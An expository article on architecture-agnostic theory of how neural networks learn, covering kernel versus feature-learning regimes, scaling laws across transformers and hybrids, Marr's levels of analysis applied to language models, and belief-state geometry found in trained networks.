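# Architecture-Agnostic Questions About How Neural Networks Learn

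## What an architecture-agnostic question is

A question about learning is architecture-agnostic when it can be stated without assuming a particular network design. Two examples are "How well could any predictor do on this text?" and "How fast does the error fall as the training set grows?" A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, and training sets these values from examples. The network's architecture is the design of that function. The best-known architecture today is the transformer, and much of what researchers know about language models is knowledge about transformers.

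Several research programs study such questions. Singular learning theory, which grew out of statistics, measures the complexity of a trained network from the geometry of its error surface. Computational mechanics, which came out of physics, works out what an optimal predictor must track. Other theorists study networks of infinite width, look for theorems under which most details of the data stop mattering, or use statistical physics to explain why error falls so regularly with scale. All these programs start from roughly the same description of a learning system.

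### The four ingredients

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide such a system into four parts. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ and weights $\theta$ into an output. The data are samples from some source whose exact distribution nobody knows. The objective, or loss, is a number $L(\theta)$ that measures how badly the network does on those samples. The learning rule changes the weights to bring the loss down, and it is nearly always some version of gradient descent:

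$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The random starting weights also count as part of the learning rule, and they matter more than one might expect.

For language models the objective is usually next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a source emits A or B with equal chance, whatever came before. A predictor that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per token. A network that gives A a probability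 of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 when A comes and 2.30 when B comes, or 1.20 on average. No network of any design can average less than 0.69 on this source, because that much loss comes from the source's own randomness. The remaining 0.51 is the reducible loss, the part that more data, size or training can remove.

### Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids

A transformer uses attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw directly on all earlier ones, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. A recurrent model reads the sequence step by step and carries a memory of fixed size. In older recurrent models the memory update is nonlinear, so training has to go through the text in order. A state-space model, such as Mamba, is a recurrent model whose update is linear in the memory (though the update can depend on the input), which allows parallel training. The families overlap,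 and *Priming* (2026) treats linear attention, a simplified form of attention, as a special case of the state-space update. Standard attention, however, needs far more memory for long texts. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, put the memory of one standard attention layer at 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, against 1.05 MiB for a Gated DeltaNet recurrent layer.

Hybrids that mix recurrent and attention layers are now in production. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, into the apps and programming interface for its assistant, Kimi. K3 uses a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially an earlier hybrid, Kimi Linear, scaled up for production. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports another hybrid, with three Kimi Delta Attention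 layers for every full-attention layer. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether findings about pure transformers also hold for hybrids.

### Infinite width, the kernel regime and feature learning

The width of a network is the number of units, or neurons, in each layer. Theorists let the width go to infinity because the network's behavior then depends only on the statistics of its units, not on any individual unit. Physicists derive the gas laws for infinitely many molecules for the same reason.

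What comes out of the limit depends on how one scales the output. Take a network with a single hidden layer of $n$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and the $a_i$ and $w_i$ are weights. At the start the weights are random, and the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ stops the sum from blowing up. A gradient step moves each unit's weights by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. Each such movement changes the output by order $1/\sqrt{n}\times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1/n$, and $n$ of them together change it by order one. So the network as a whole learns while no unit in it moves noticeably. This is the kernel regime, which many papers call the lazy regime.

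Since the weights stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation holds all the way through training:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient at $\theta_0$ acts as a fixed list of input features, and training only changes how much weight each one gets. For a squared-error loss, this amounts to kernel regression, an older method that predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, which depends on the architecture but does not change during training.

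If we replace $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $1/n$ and raise the learning rate to match, each unit has to move by an amount of order one before the output changes appreciably, so the internal representations adapt to the data. This is called feature learning, or the rich regime. The contrast also appears at finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a 200-unit network learns to imitate a three-unit network. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster along the directions of the three target units, while with a multiplier of 30 they hardly move, though the loss still falls.

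Exact calculation is easiest in the kernel regime, but large networks mostly operate outside it. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) places state-of-the-art networks in the feature-learning regime. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, is a partial exception, as some recent evidence suggests it stays close to the kernel regime. Kernel-regime theory also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs.

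### Three ways to leave the architecture out

Some statements concern only the data, or an optimal predictor of the data, and mention no network. For example, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate at which uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer, which is a property of the text alone. Other statements describe an ideal learner, meaning a mathematically defined predictor such as an exact Bayesian one. They don't establish whether a trained network comes close to that ideal.

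A statement can also hold for every model that meets certain conditions. For example, one theorem says that any neural network architecture, in suitable limits, enters the kernel regime. Its conditions are demanding, and the last few paragraphs give a reason to doubt that working networks satisfy them. Sometimes, though, a conclusion still holds when its conditions fail. When gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ runs on a loss shaped like a parabola with curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta s$, so once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$ the weights overshoot by more each time. This is true whatever model produced the parabola. Real networks do not have parabolic losses, but when Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on a standard image dataset in 2021, using the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature climbed to about $2/\eta$ in each and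 hovered there. Later theory attributes this to the non-parabolic part of the loss, which makes the growing oscillations push the weights toward flatter regions.

Or the architecture can enter only through a few measured numbers. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids on identical data, at sizes up to about a billion parameters, and fitted each family with the same law:

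$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the irreducible loss. The scaling exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were statistically indistinguishable across the three. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The exponent magnifies this difference, so the hybrid needs only about 57% as many tokens as the transformer, or $(83.7/94.9)^{1/0.22}$, to bring the data term down to a given value. This comparison assumes that the exponents are shared. They may still differ, since the fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.18 to 0.25.

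"What does this attention head do?" is not an architecture-agnostic question, because a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, and a purely recurrent model has none. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, the question is more about how a system computes than what it computes. Questions like this can still be very good ones. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines how hybrids retrieve information from earlier in a text and finds that the linear-attention layers prepare the query that the full attention layers then use. An engineer deciding which layers to remove from a hybrid would want to know this, but someone working on a model without that division of labor would have to study its retrieval separately.

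### Three meanings of "universality"

Universality means that many different systems share the same value of some quantity because most of their details do not affect it. Researchers use the word for claims of very different strength.

Some of these claims are limit theorems. A familiar example is the central limit theorem, by which the rescaled sum of many independent random terms follows a bell curve that depends only on the terms' mean and variance. The sum inside a very wide random layer behaves this way, so in the limit it doesn't matter whether the starting weights came from coin flips or from a bell curve of the same variance. Since a claim like this has a proof, people can dispute only whether its assumptions fit the case at hand.

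Other claims concern a shared exponent. The term "universality" comes from physics, where a universality class is a group of systems with the same exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models form such a class, with a loss that falls as the one-third power of training time and in inverse proportion to both width and depth. Changes to the data or to architectural details would then affect the coefficients but not the exponents. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. The exponent could also be the same for every architecture without being one third. The fits in *Olmo Hybrid* support a shared exponent, but their data exponents lie between 0.21 and 0.23.

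In its loosest use, "architecture-agnostic" describes a similarity observed among trained networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely the internal dimensions of 162 trained vision models recur in the other models. The mean score was 0.196, against a noise floor of 0.030. Untrained versions of the same architectures scored 0.047, so most of the similarity comes from training. Some dimensions recur much more than others, however (the standard deviation was 0.112).

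In this third use, the word "similar" is ambiguous. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it might refer to features, to the roles of individual neurons or to a whole algorithm, and that researchers rarely specify which. In research on modular addition (clock arithmetic), whether networks count as similar has depended on what is compared. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found networks that had apparently learned different circuits for the task, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared the shapes that the internal activations of those same architectures trace out, and concluded that they all use the same class of shapes.

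### Agnostic questions with architecture-dependent answers

The answer to a question can depend on the architecture even when the question doesn't mention one. For example, suppose the question is where a particular object in a five-object shell game ends up after a long list of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this for lists of every length. A suitable recurrent model can, by applying the swaps one at a time. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on a version of the task, the recurrent model stayed near-perfect at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. The transformer did better at looking up one bit in a long list. It stayed near-perfect, while the recurrent model, which has a fixed memory, fell to 68% accuracy at 128 bits, where guessing would get 50%.

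"Recurrent or transformer" is too coarse a description even so. The recurrent layer in these experiments updates its memory, at full strength, with the matrix $I - 2kk^{\top}$, where $k$ is a vector of length one. For $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ the two possible updates are

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - kk^{\top} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

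The matrix with the factor of 2 swaps two entries exactly. Without the factor, the update averages the entries, so they can no longer be told apart. Recurrent models without it scored 22% after 128 updates, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The answer to a question stated without reference to any network therefore depended on one constant in the update rule.

Researchers who do architecture-agnostic work hope that their results will still apply when architectures change, so that they do not have to start again whenever engineers replace the transformer or combine it with something else. However, a result general enough to cover every network may be too abstract to help anyone build, train or understand a particular one.

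## Asking what a network computes, how, and with what parts

Neuroscientists met a similar trade-off between detail and generality in the 1970s. They could record what made single cells in the visual system fire, but, as Marr complained in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), finding a cell that responds to hands does not tell anyone how to program a hand detector. Marr proposed that a full understanding of an information-processing device has to cover three levels:

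- The computational level: what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level: how it represents its input and output, and what procedure leads from one to the other.
- The implementation level: which physical parts carry out the procedure.

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. It adds because addition is the operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and a refund cancels a purchase. This is true whether the register works in binary or decimal. The register might use the schoolbook algorithm of adding digits from the right and carrying, which a child with a pencil can also follow using quite different parts. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely", since some algorithms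 suit some hardware better than others but there is usually a wide choice.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models and puts weights and units at the implementation level. Implementation-level questions therefore depend on the architecture, while computational-level questions are architecture-agnostic. An algorithm may or may not carry over from one design to another. Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning differently, into a physics (a mechanics of the training process) and a biology (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside). Unlike the cash register, a network is trained, and its training objective is usually the "why" at the computational level.

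### A coin predictor at three levels

Suppose we train a network on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence comes from a new coin, and the coin's probability of heads, $p$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (a uniform prior). After $n$ tosses with $k$ heads, the network has to give a probability that the next toss is heads. The answer that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss is

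$$P(\text{heads}\mid k,n)=\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The integrals average $p$ over all possible coins, giving more weight to coins that make the observed tosses likely. After three heads in four tosses, the answer is 4/6, or 0.67. This is below the observed frequency of 0.75 because four tosses are weak evidence.

Several algorithms produce these answers. One keeps two counts, $k$ and $n$, and divides at the end. Another keeps $n$ and a running prediction $m$, which starts at 1/2. After each toss it replaces $m$ with $m+(x-m)/(n+3)$, where $x$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $n$ is the number of tosses before this one. A third only approximates the formula. It keeps a list of candidate probabilities of heads, say $p = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$, multiplies each one's weight by $p$ after heads and by $1-p$ after tails, and uses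 their weighted average as its prediction.

Many circuits can carry out each algorithm. For the counting algorithm, a recurrent layer can add to two stored numbers as the tosses come in and leave the division to later layers. A transformer can count and divide in a single attention step. It attends equally to each toss and twice as much to a marker at the start of the sequence whose value is 1/2, which yields $(k + 2\cdot\tfrac12)/(n+2)$.

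### What evidence tells rival answers apart

A computational-level claim is about a network's outputs and how they should change when the data source changes. If most of the training coins are close to fair, the best answer moves toward one half. For one such source, the best answer after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+10)/(n+20)$, which is 0.54 for three heads in four tosses. A network that only reports the observed frequency would give 0.75 however we chose the coins.

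A network's outputs can't show whether it keeps two counts or updates a running prediction, because both algorithms give the same answer for every possible sequence. Outputs do help when algorithms make different errors. After three heads in four flips, the list of eleven candidate coins gives 0.66, which is hard to tell from the exact answer of 0.67 in a real network. After 100 heads in a row, it gives 0.999997, while the exact answer is 0.990. Marr likewise observed that vision algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Behavioral evidence of this kind was the main reason he and Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes.

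We have to examine a network's internals to distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input. Suppose that, after three heads in four tosses, we find the internal number that stands for $n$ and change it from 4 to 40. A network that keeps counts will now give heads a probability of 4/42, or about 0.10. A network that keeps a running prediction will still give 0.67, though the next toss will change it less. We can test the implementation by disabling particular parts. In the transformer above, blocking attention to the start marker should change the predicted probability from 0.67 to 0.75.

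### A prediction about language models

The next-token training objective has testable consequences, even though nobody can write down the ideal predictor for internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived three in *Embers of Autoregression*, an analysis they explicitly place at Marr's computational level. Language models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They should also do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if the task has only one right answer. The likelihood of the input should matter too, but less.

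The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

In a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one message fits a given ciphertext, so a model that knew the cipher perfectly could identify the message from the first factor alone. A trained model's knowledge is imperfect, so several messages remain possible. If the first factor is ten times larger for the right message than for a wrong one, but the wrong message is a hundred times likelier as text, the wrong message comes out ten times likelier overall.

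McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple deterministic procedure can solve. For the likely texts they took 100 sentences from a news site. They had another language model swap some words for improbable ones of the same length, and then shuffled the results to get very unlikely texts. Both models spelled nearly all of 1,000 test words correctly, so trouble with letters was not the explanation. For GPT-4 the results included these:

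| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likelier case | Accuracy, less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-place shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a 13-place shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues predict only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that any are impossible. They barely mention architecture in their reasoning, but both models they tested were transformers, so the experiment doesn't show that a recurrent model would behave the same way. It also reveals little about the algorithm, though *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, with shift ciphers, GPT-4o was equally accurate at every letter position only for English words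 and a shift of three, which suggests that it had memorized that mapping.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. It still decoded shift ciphers with 92% accuracy for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, partly because o1-preview was close to perfect on both, but it reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Even when accuracy was nearly equal, the model sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare task, as when it formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9% accuracy) rather than the first (100%). Much stronger reasoning models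 have appeared since, and even one that makes no mistakes on these tasks could still use more tokens on the rare ones.

### The just-so-story objection

Psychologists had already argued for years over explanations of this kind. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the view that one can explain human behavior from the ideal solution to a task without studying mental processes. A year later Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modelers can make almost any behavior look optimal because they have so much freedom to choose the prior, the likelihood and the payoffs.

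In the coin example, every answer between 0 and 1 is optimal under some prior. Someone who sees three heads in four tosses and puts the chance of another head at 0.9 is behaving optimally if they began as if they had already seen 14 heads and no tails. An answer of 0.3 is optimal for someone who began as if they had seen two heads and 12 tails.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that this confuses a framework with a model. Like the theory of evolution by natural selection, the Bayesian framework can't be refuted directly, but a specific model makes predictions that can fail. For instance, the model predicts that the person with the 14 imaginary heads will give heads a probability of 0.94 before the first toss, and if they say 0.5, the model is wrong. Griffiths and colleagues added that other kinds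 of models have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modelers use optimality as a tool for explaining behavior and seldom claim that people are optimal. They compared a computational-level account to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing muscle or bone. The underlying algorithm need not look Bayesian either. A mind that stores past examples and recalls the ones most similar to the present case can approximate Bayesian inference.

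In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) took this to mean that few if any researchers think the brain actually performs Bayesian computations. Some earlier statements were bolder. In 2006 Nick Chater, a coauthor of the reply, had written with two colleagues that in core domains human cognition "approaches an optimal level of performance". But the reply's distinction between models and frameworks is sound, and it means the dispute depends on whether anything other than the behavior itself determines the prior.

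When a network is trained on artificial data, the experimenter chooses the distribution that generates the data. If the coins' biases are drawn from a uniform distribution, the ideal estimate of the probability of heads after three heads in four tosses is 0.67, and nobody can adjust it afterward to fit what the network does. The objection therefore has much less force here than in psychology. The aerodynamics comparison also matters less as a defense, because researchers can record and alter everything inside a network and so test the ideal answer and the mechanism together.

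Commercial language models fall somewhere in between. McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect in advance and measured frequency independently of the models' answers (the 13-place cipher is about 60 times as common in internet text as the two-place one), so their account is much more than a just-so story. Their account of o1 is looser. They say that o1 scores high because it was trained to reason, and that it is still sensitive to probability because it was trained to predict the next token, but OpenAI has not published the details of the reasoning training. If either result can be attributed to one of two pressures of unknown strength, neither is a strong test of the account.

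### A network whose data source is fully known

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) point out in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* that even complete knowledge of the data source leaves a gap in our understanding of the network. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols. Each group is generated from a parent variable that is + or − with equal probability. Two child variables each copy the parent's value with probability $p$. The three symbols give the values of the parent and the two children in random order. There are three contexts, with $p$ equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own set of symbols.

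An ideal learner that has seen only the children tracks the log-odds of the parent's value. Each child adds or subtracts $\lambda=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p=0.8$, one + child makes a + parent 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and two that disagree leave it at 50%. These log-odds are a simple case of a belief state.

For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context and withheld from training every case in that context where the network had to predict the parent after seeing both children. The network could still learn what a single child implied about the parent in that context. The ideal-learner analysis doesn't predict how the network will handle two children there, because any predictor that is optimal on the training cases counts as ideal, regardless of what it does on the withheld ones. Mohammadpour and Franke instead reasoned from the architecture that a network might reuse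 in the chosen context the procedure it had learned in the others, if it represents symbols with similar roles in similar ways.

The networks largely generalized to the withheld cases. Their error there was about ten times their overall error, but far below that of a random baseline. Attention averaged the two children's representations rather than simply adding up log-odds. This preserved the direction of the evidence but lost the amount, so two + children looked like one. The final normalization step, which rescales the network's internal vector to a standard size, recovered the count. The parts of the vectors that mark which variable a symbol stands for sum to zero over the three variables, so they partly cancel when attention averages two of them. The resulting vector is shorter, and rescaling it magnifies the evidence. A network without this normalization would have to count in some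 other way.

Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the networks used this internal belief by raising and lowering it directly. The predictions for the parent and the unseen second child moved together, closely following Bayes' rule.

On the withheld cases, two agreeing children produced log-odds short of $2\lambda$, because the vector shrank only 67% as much as it did in the other contexts. A richer ideal learner that assumed from the start that all contexts share the same structure would predict that the networks generalize. But the training data do not require that assumption, so the theorist would again be choosing a prior to suit the behavior. This learner would also predict exactly $2\lambda$ and so miss the shortfall, which Mohammadpour and Franke trace to many small misalignments between the network's components.

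## Belief states: what an optimal predictor must keep track of

A predictor doesn't have to store its entire input. Two counts are enough to predict the coin in the earlier example, and a single number, the log-odds, is enough for the parent variable in Mohammadpour and Franke's experiment. Computational mechanics is a theory of how much information an optimal predictor can discard. James Crutchfield and Karl Young laid its foundations in *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989), and Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved its central theorems in *Computational Mechanics* (2001).

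### Pasts that predict the same future

The basic step is to group pasts by the futures they predict. Two pasts $w$ and $w'$ belong together if every possible continuation is equally probable after both:

$$w \sim w' \iff P(\text{future}\mid w)=P(\text{future}\mid w')$$

Each such group is a causal state. For the coin, heads-tails-tails and tails-tails-heads belong to the same causal state, because the order of the tosses carries no information about the coin. Someone who knows only the causal state can predict as well as someone who remembers the whole past, and Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no coarser grouping has this property. The definition uses only the probabilities of sequences, so the causal states depend on the data and not on the network we train.

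### Updating a belief

Causal states are easiest to work with when the data come from a hidden Markov model, a source with a fixed set of hidden states. At each step, the source emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, so the best it can do is hold a belief state $\eta$, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

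Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. When token $x$ arrives, the belief changes to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule followed by one step of the source's own dynamics.

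Take a source with two hidden states, A and B. It keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step, and it emits "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The matrix for "1" is then

$$T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\times0.9 & 0.8\times0.1\\ 0.2\times0.1 & 0.2\times0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose we start with an even belief, $(0.5, 0.5)$. A "1" makes it 80% likely that the source was in A when it emitted the token. The source may have switched since, so the belief that it is in A now is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. A second "1" raises the probability to about 0.92, or 0.84 after the possible switch. If the second token had been "0", the belief would have fallen to 0.43. The order of tokens matters here, unlike with the coin: "0" followed by "1" gives 0.57 rather than 0.43, because recent tokens are stronger evidence about the current state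 than older ones.

A long run of 1s moves the belief closer and closer to 0.87 without ever reaching it, so this source has infinitely many belief states even though it has only two hidden states. Predicting a source can therefore require keeping track of far more states than generating it does. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line segment. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With more, it is a point in a higher-dimensional version of the triangle, called a simplex. The belief-state geometry is the pattern that all reachable beliefs form inside this shape.

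### The same next token, but different beliefs

In the two-state source, the probability that the next token is "1" is $0.2+0.6\,\eta_A$, where $\eta_A$ is the belief in A. Anyone who knows this probability can work out the belief from it, but that isn't true of every source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random bit is next, so the probability of another 1 is one half. The probability of a 1 is also one half after "10", because two cases are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random bit and another 0 must follow, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 must follow. If the next token is a 1 in both sequences, an observer who has read "011" knows that a 0 comes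 next, while one who has read "101" knows that the next token is a random bit.

A recurrent model can access earlier tokens only through its memory, so if it discarded the difference between "01" and "10", it could not recover that difference when a later prediction depended on it. An optimal recurrent model therefore has to keep distinct beliefs separate, even if we train it only to predict the next token. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and work out the difference later. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, it is much less obvious that transformers must keep beliefs separate, and whether they do is a question for experiments.

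### Finding beliefs inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The state tends to persist, and each state is most likely to emit its own token. Each new token applies one of three fixed maps that shrink and bend the triangle of beliefs. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself.

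They looked for this fractal in the residual stream, the vector (here of 64 numbers) that a transformer keeps at each position and that each layer adds to. For every possible input, they recorded this vector $a$ and calculated the exact belief $b$. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that bring $Wa+c$ closest to $b$ on average, a fitted map known as a linear probe. The probe defined a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations projected onto that plane formed the predicted fractal.

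The fractal appeared gradually over training, so it did not come from the architecture or the starting weights. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs, so that each input was paired with another input's belief, made the fitted points collapse to the center of the triangle.

The fractal is less telling than it looks, though. In Mess3 the three next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so they form the same fractal, and no linear probe can tell the two apart. A transformer trained on Mess3 learns to output those probabilities anyway. (It was still not a foregone conclusion that a linear probe would find them, since the final layer works with their logarithms.)

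A better test is a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. They had to combine the activations of all layers to get this result, because no single layer held the whole geometry. That makes sense, because a transformer can drop a distinction before its last layer if the next token does not depend on it.

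The theory doesn't require the representation to be linear, either. An earlier transformer, built by hand, predicts this last source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The finding that gradient descent arrives at linear representations is empirical.

### The same geometry in recurrent networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) repeated the experiment with four architectures: a transformer, a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU. The LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. All four networks had four layers of width 64 and read eight tokens at a time.

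Their three main sources were Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. Bloch Walk produces four tokens with the probabilities we would get by repeatedly measuring a qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate it. Neither a finite-state hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate Moon, but a model that tracks just three numbers can. "Quantum" and "post-quantum" describe the smallest model that can produce the data. The data are ordinary sequences of tokens, and the networks ran on ordinary computers.

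For these sources, the belief update has the same formula as before, but the entries of $\eta$ and $T^{(x)}$ may be negative, so $\eta$ is no longer a list of probabilities. For Bloch Walk, $\eta$ amounts to a point in a disk, starting at the center, $(0,0)$. With the settings used in the experiment, token 0 moves the point to $(0,\,0.27)$, and token 2 then moves it to $(0.27,\,-0.26)$. A network can easily store such a point because its activations are practically continuous numbers and can be negative. Storing states this way is not a shortcut to quantum computing, because the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

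All four architectures learned the predicted geometry of each source. The probe's error was far lower for the trained networks than for untrained ones of the same design. For the transformer and the LSTM on Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 rounds of training.

Riechers and colleagues also checked whether the networks had merely learned to go by the last three tokens. They worked out the beliefs of an order-3 Markov approximation, a model that ignores everything earlier. With four tokens there are 64 possible three-token histories, as many as a layer has units, so a lack of room could not explain a poor fit. They then compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the networks' versions of them. A perfect match would give an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 1:

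| Source | Exact beliefs | Order-3 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

These figures are for the transformer and the LSTM. They rule out a simple three-token lookup, but Bloch Walk has the same weakness as Mess3: its next-token probabilities determine the belief. A fourth source, FRDN, provides better evidence. It has only two tokens, and its beliefs vary in three dimensions while its next-token probabilities vary in just one. All four architectures learned its geometry too. These results support the claim that different architectures converge on the same beliefs, though they come from very small networks and a single random seed.

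### How attention constrains the update

Two networks can arrive at the same beliefs by different routes. The exact update is recursive: each new belief depends on the one before, which suits a recurrent model. A transformer layer handles all positions in parallel, and its attention step can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that attention can do under this constraint:

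$$\hat\eta = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\eta_s-\pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token has arrived, $d$ is the number of tokens so far, and $\eta_s$ is the belief we would hold now if token $s$ were the only one we had seen.

In the two-state source above, a single "1" raises the belief in A by 0.24, and 0.8 of that increase, or 0.19, remains one step later. After two 1s the formula gives $0.5+0.24+0.19=0.93$, but the exact belief is 0.84. After three it gives 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. The formula adds up the effects of the tokens without accounting for the evidence already provided by the others.

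In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found two different fractals. The one after the attention step closely matched the constrained formula, at least for moderately informative tokens. The feedforward part, which processes each position separately, then transformed it into the exact belief geometry. They could also predict the attention weights. If Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a token's influence is multiplied by $1-3x$ at each step, or 0.55 for $x=0.15$, and the measured weights fell at that rate.

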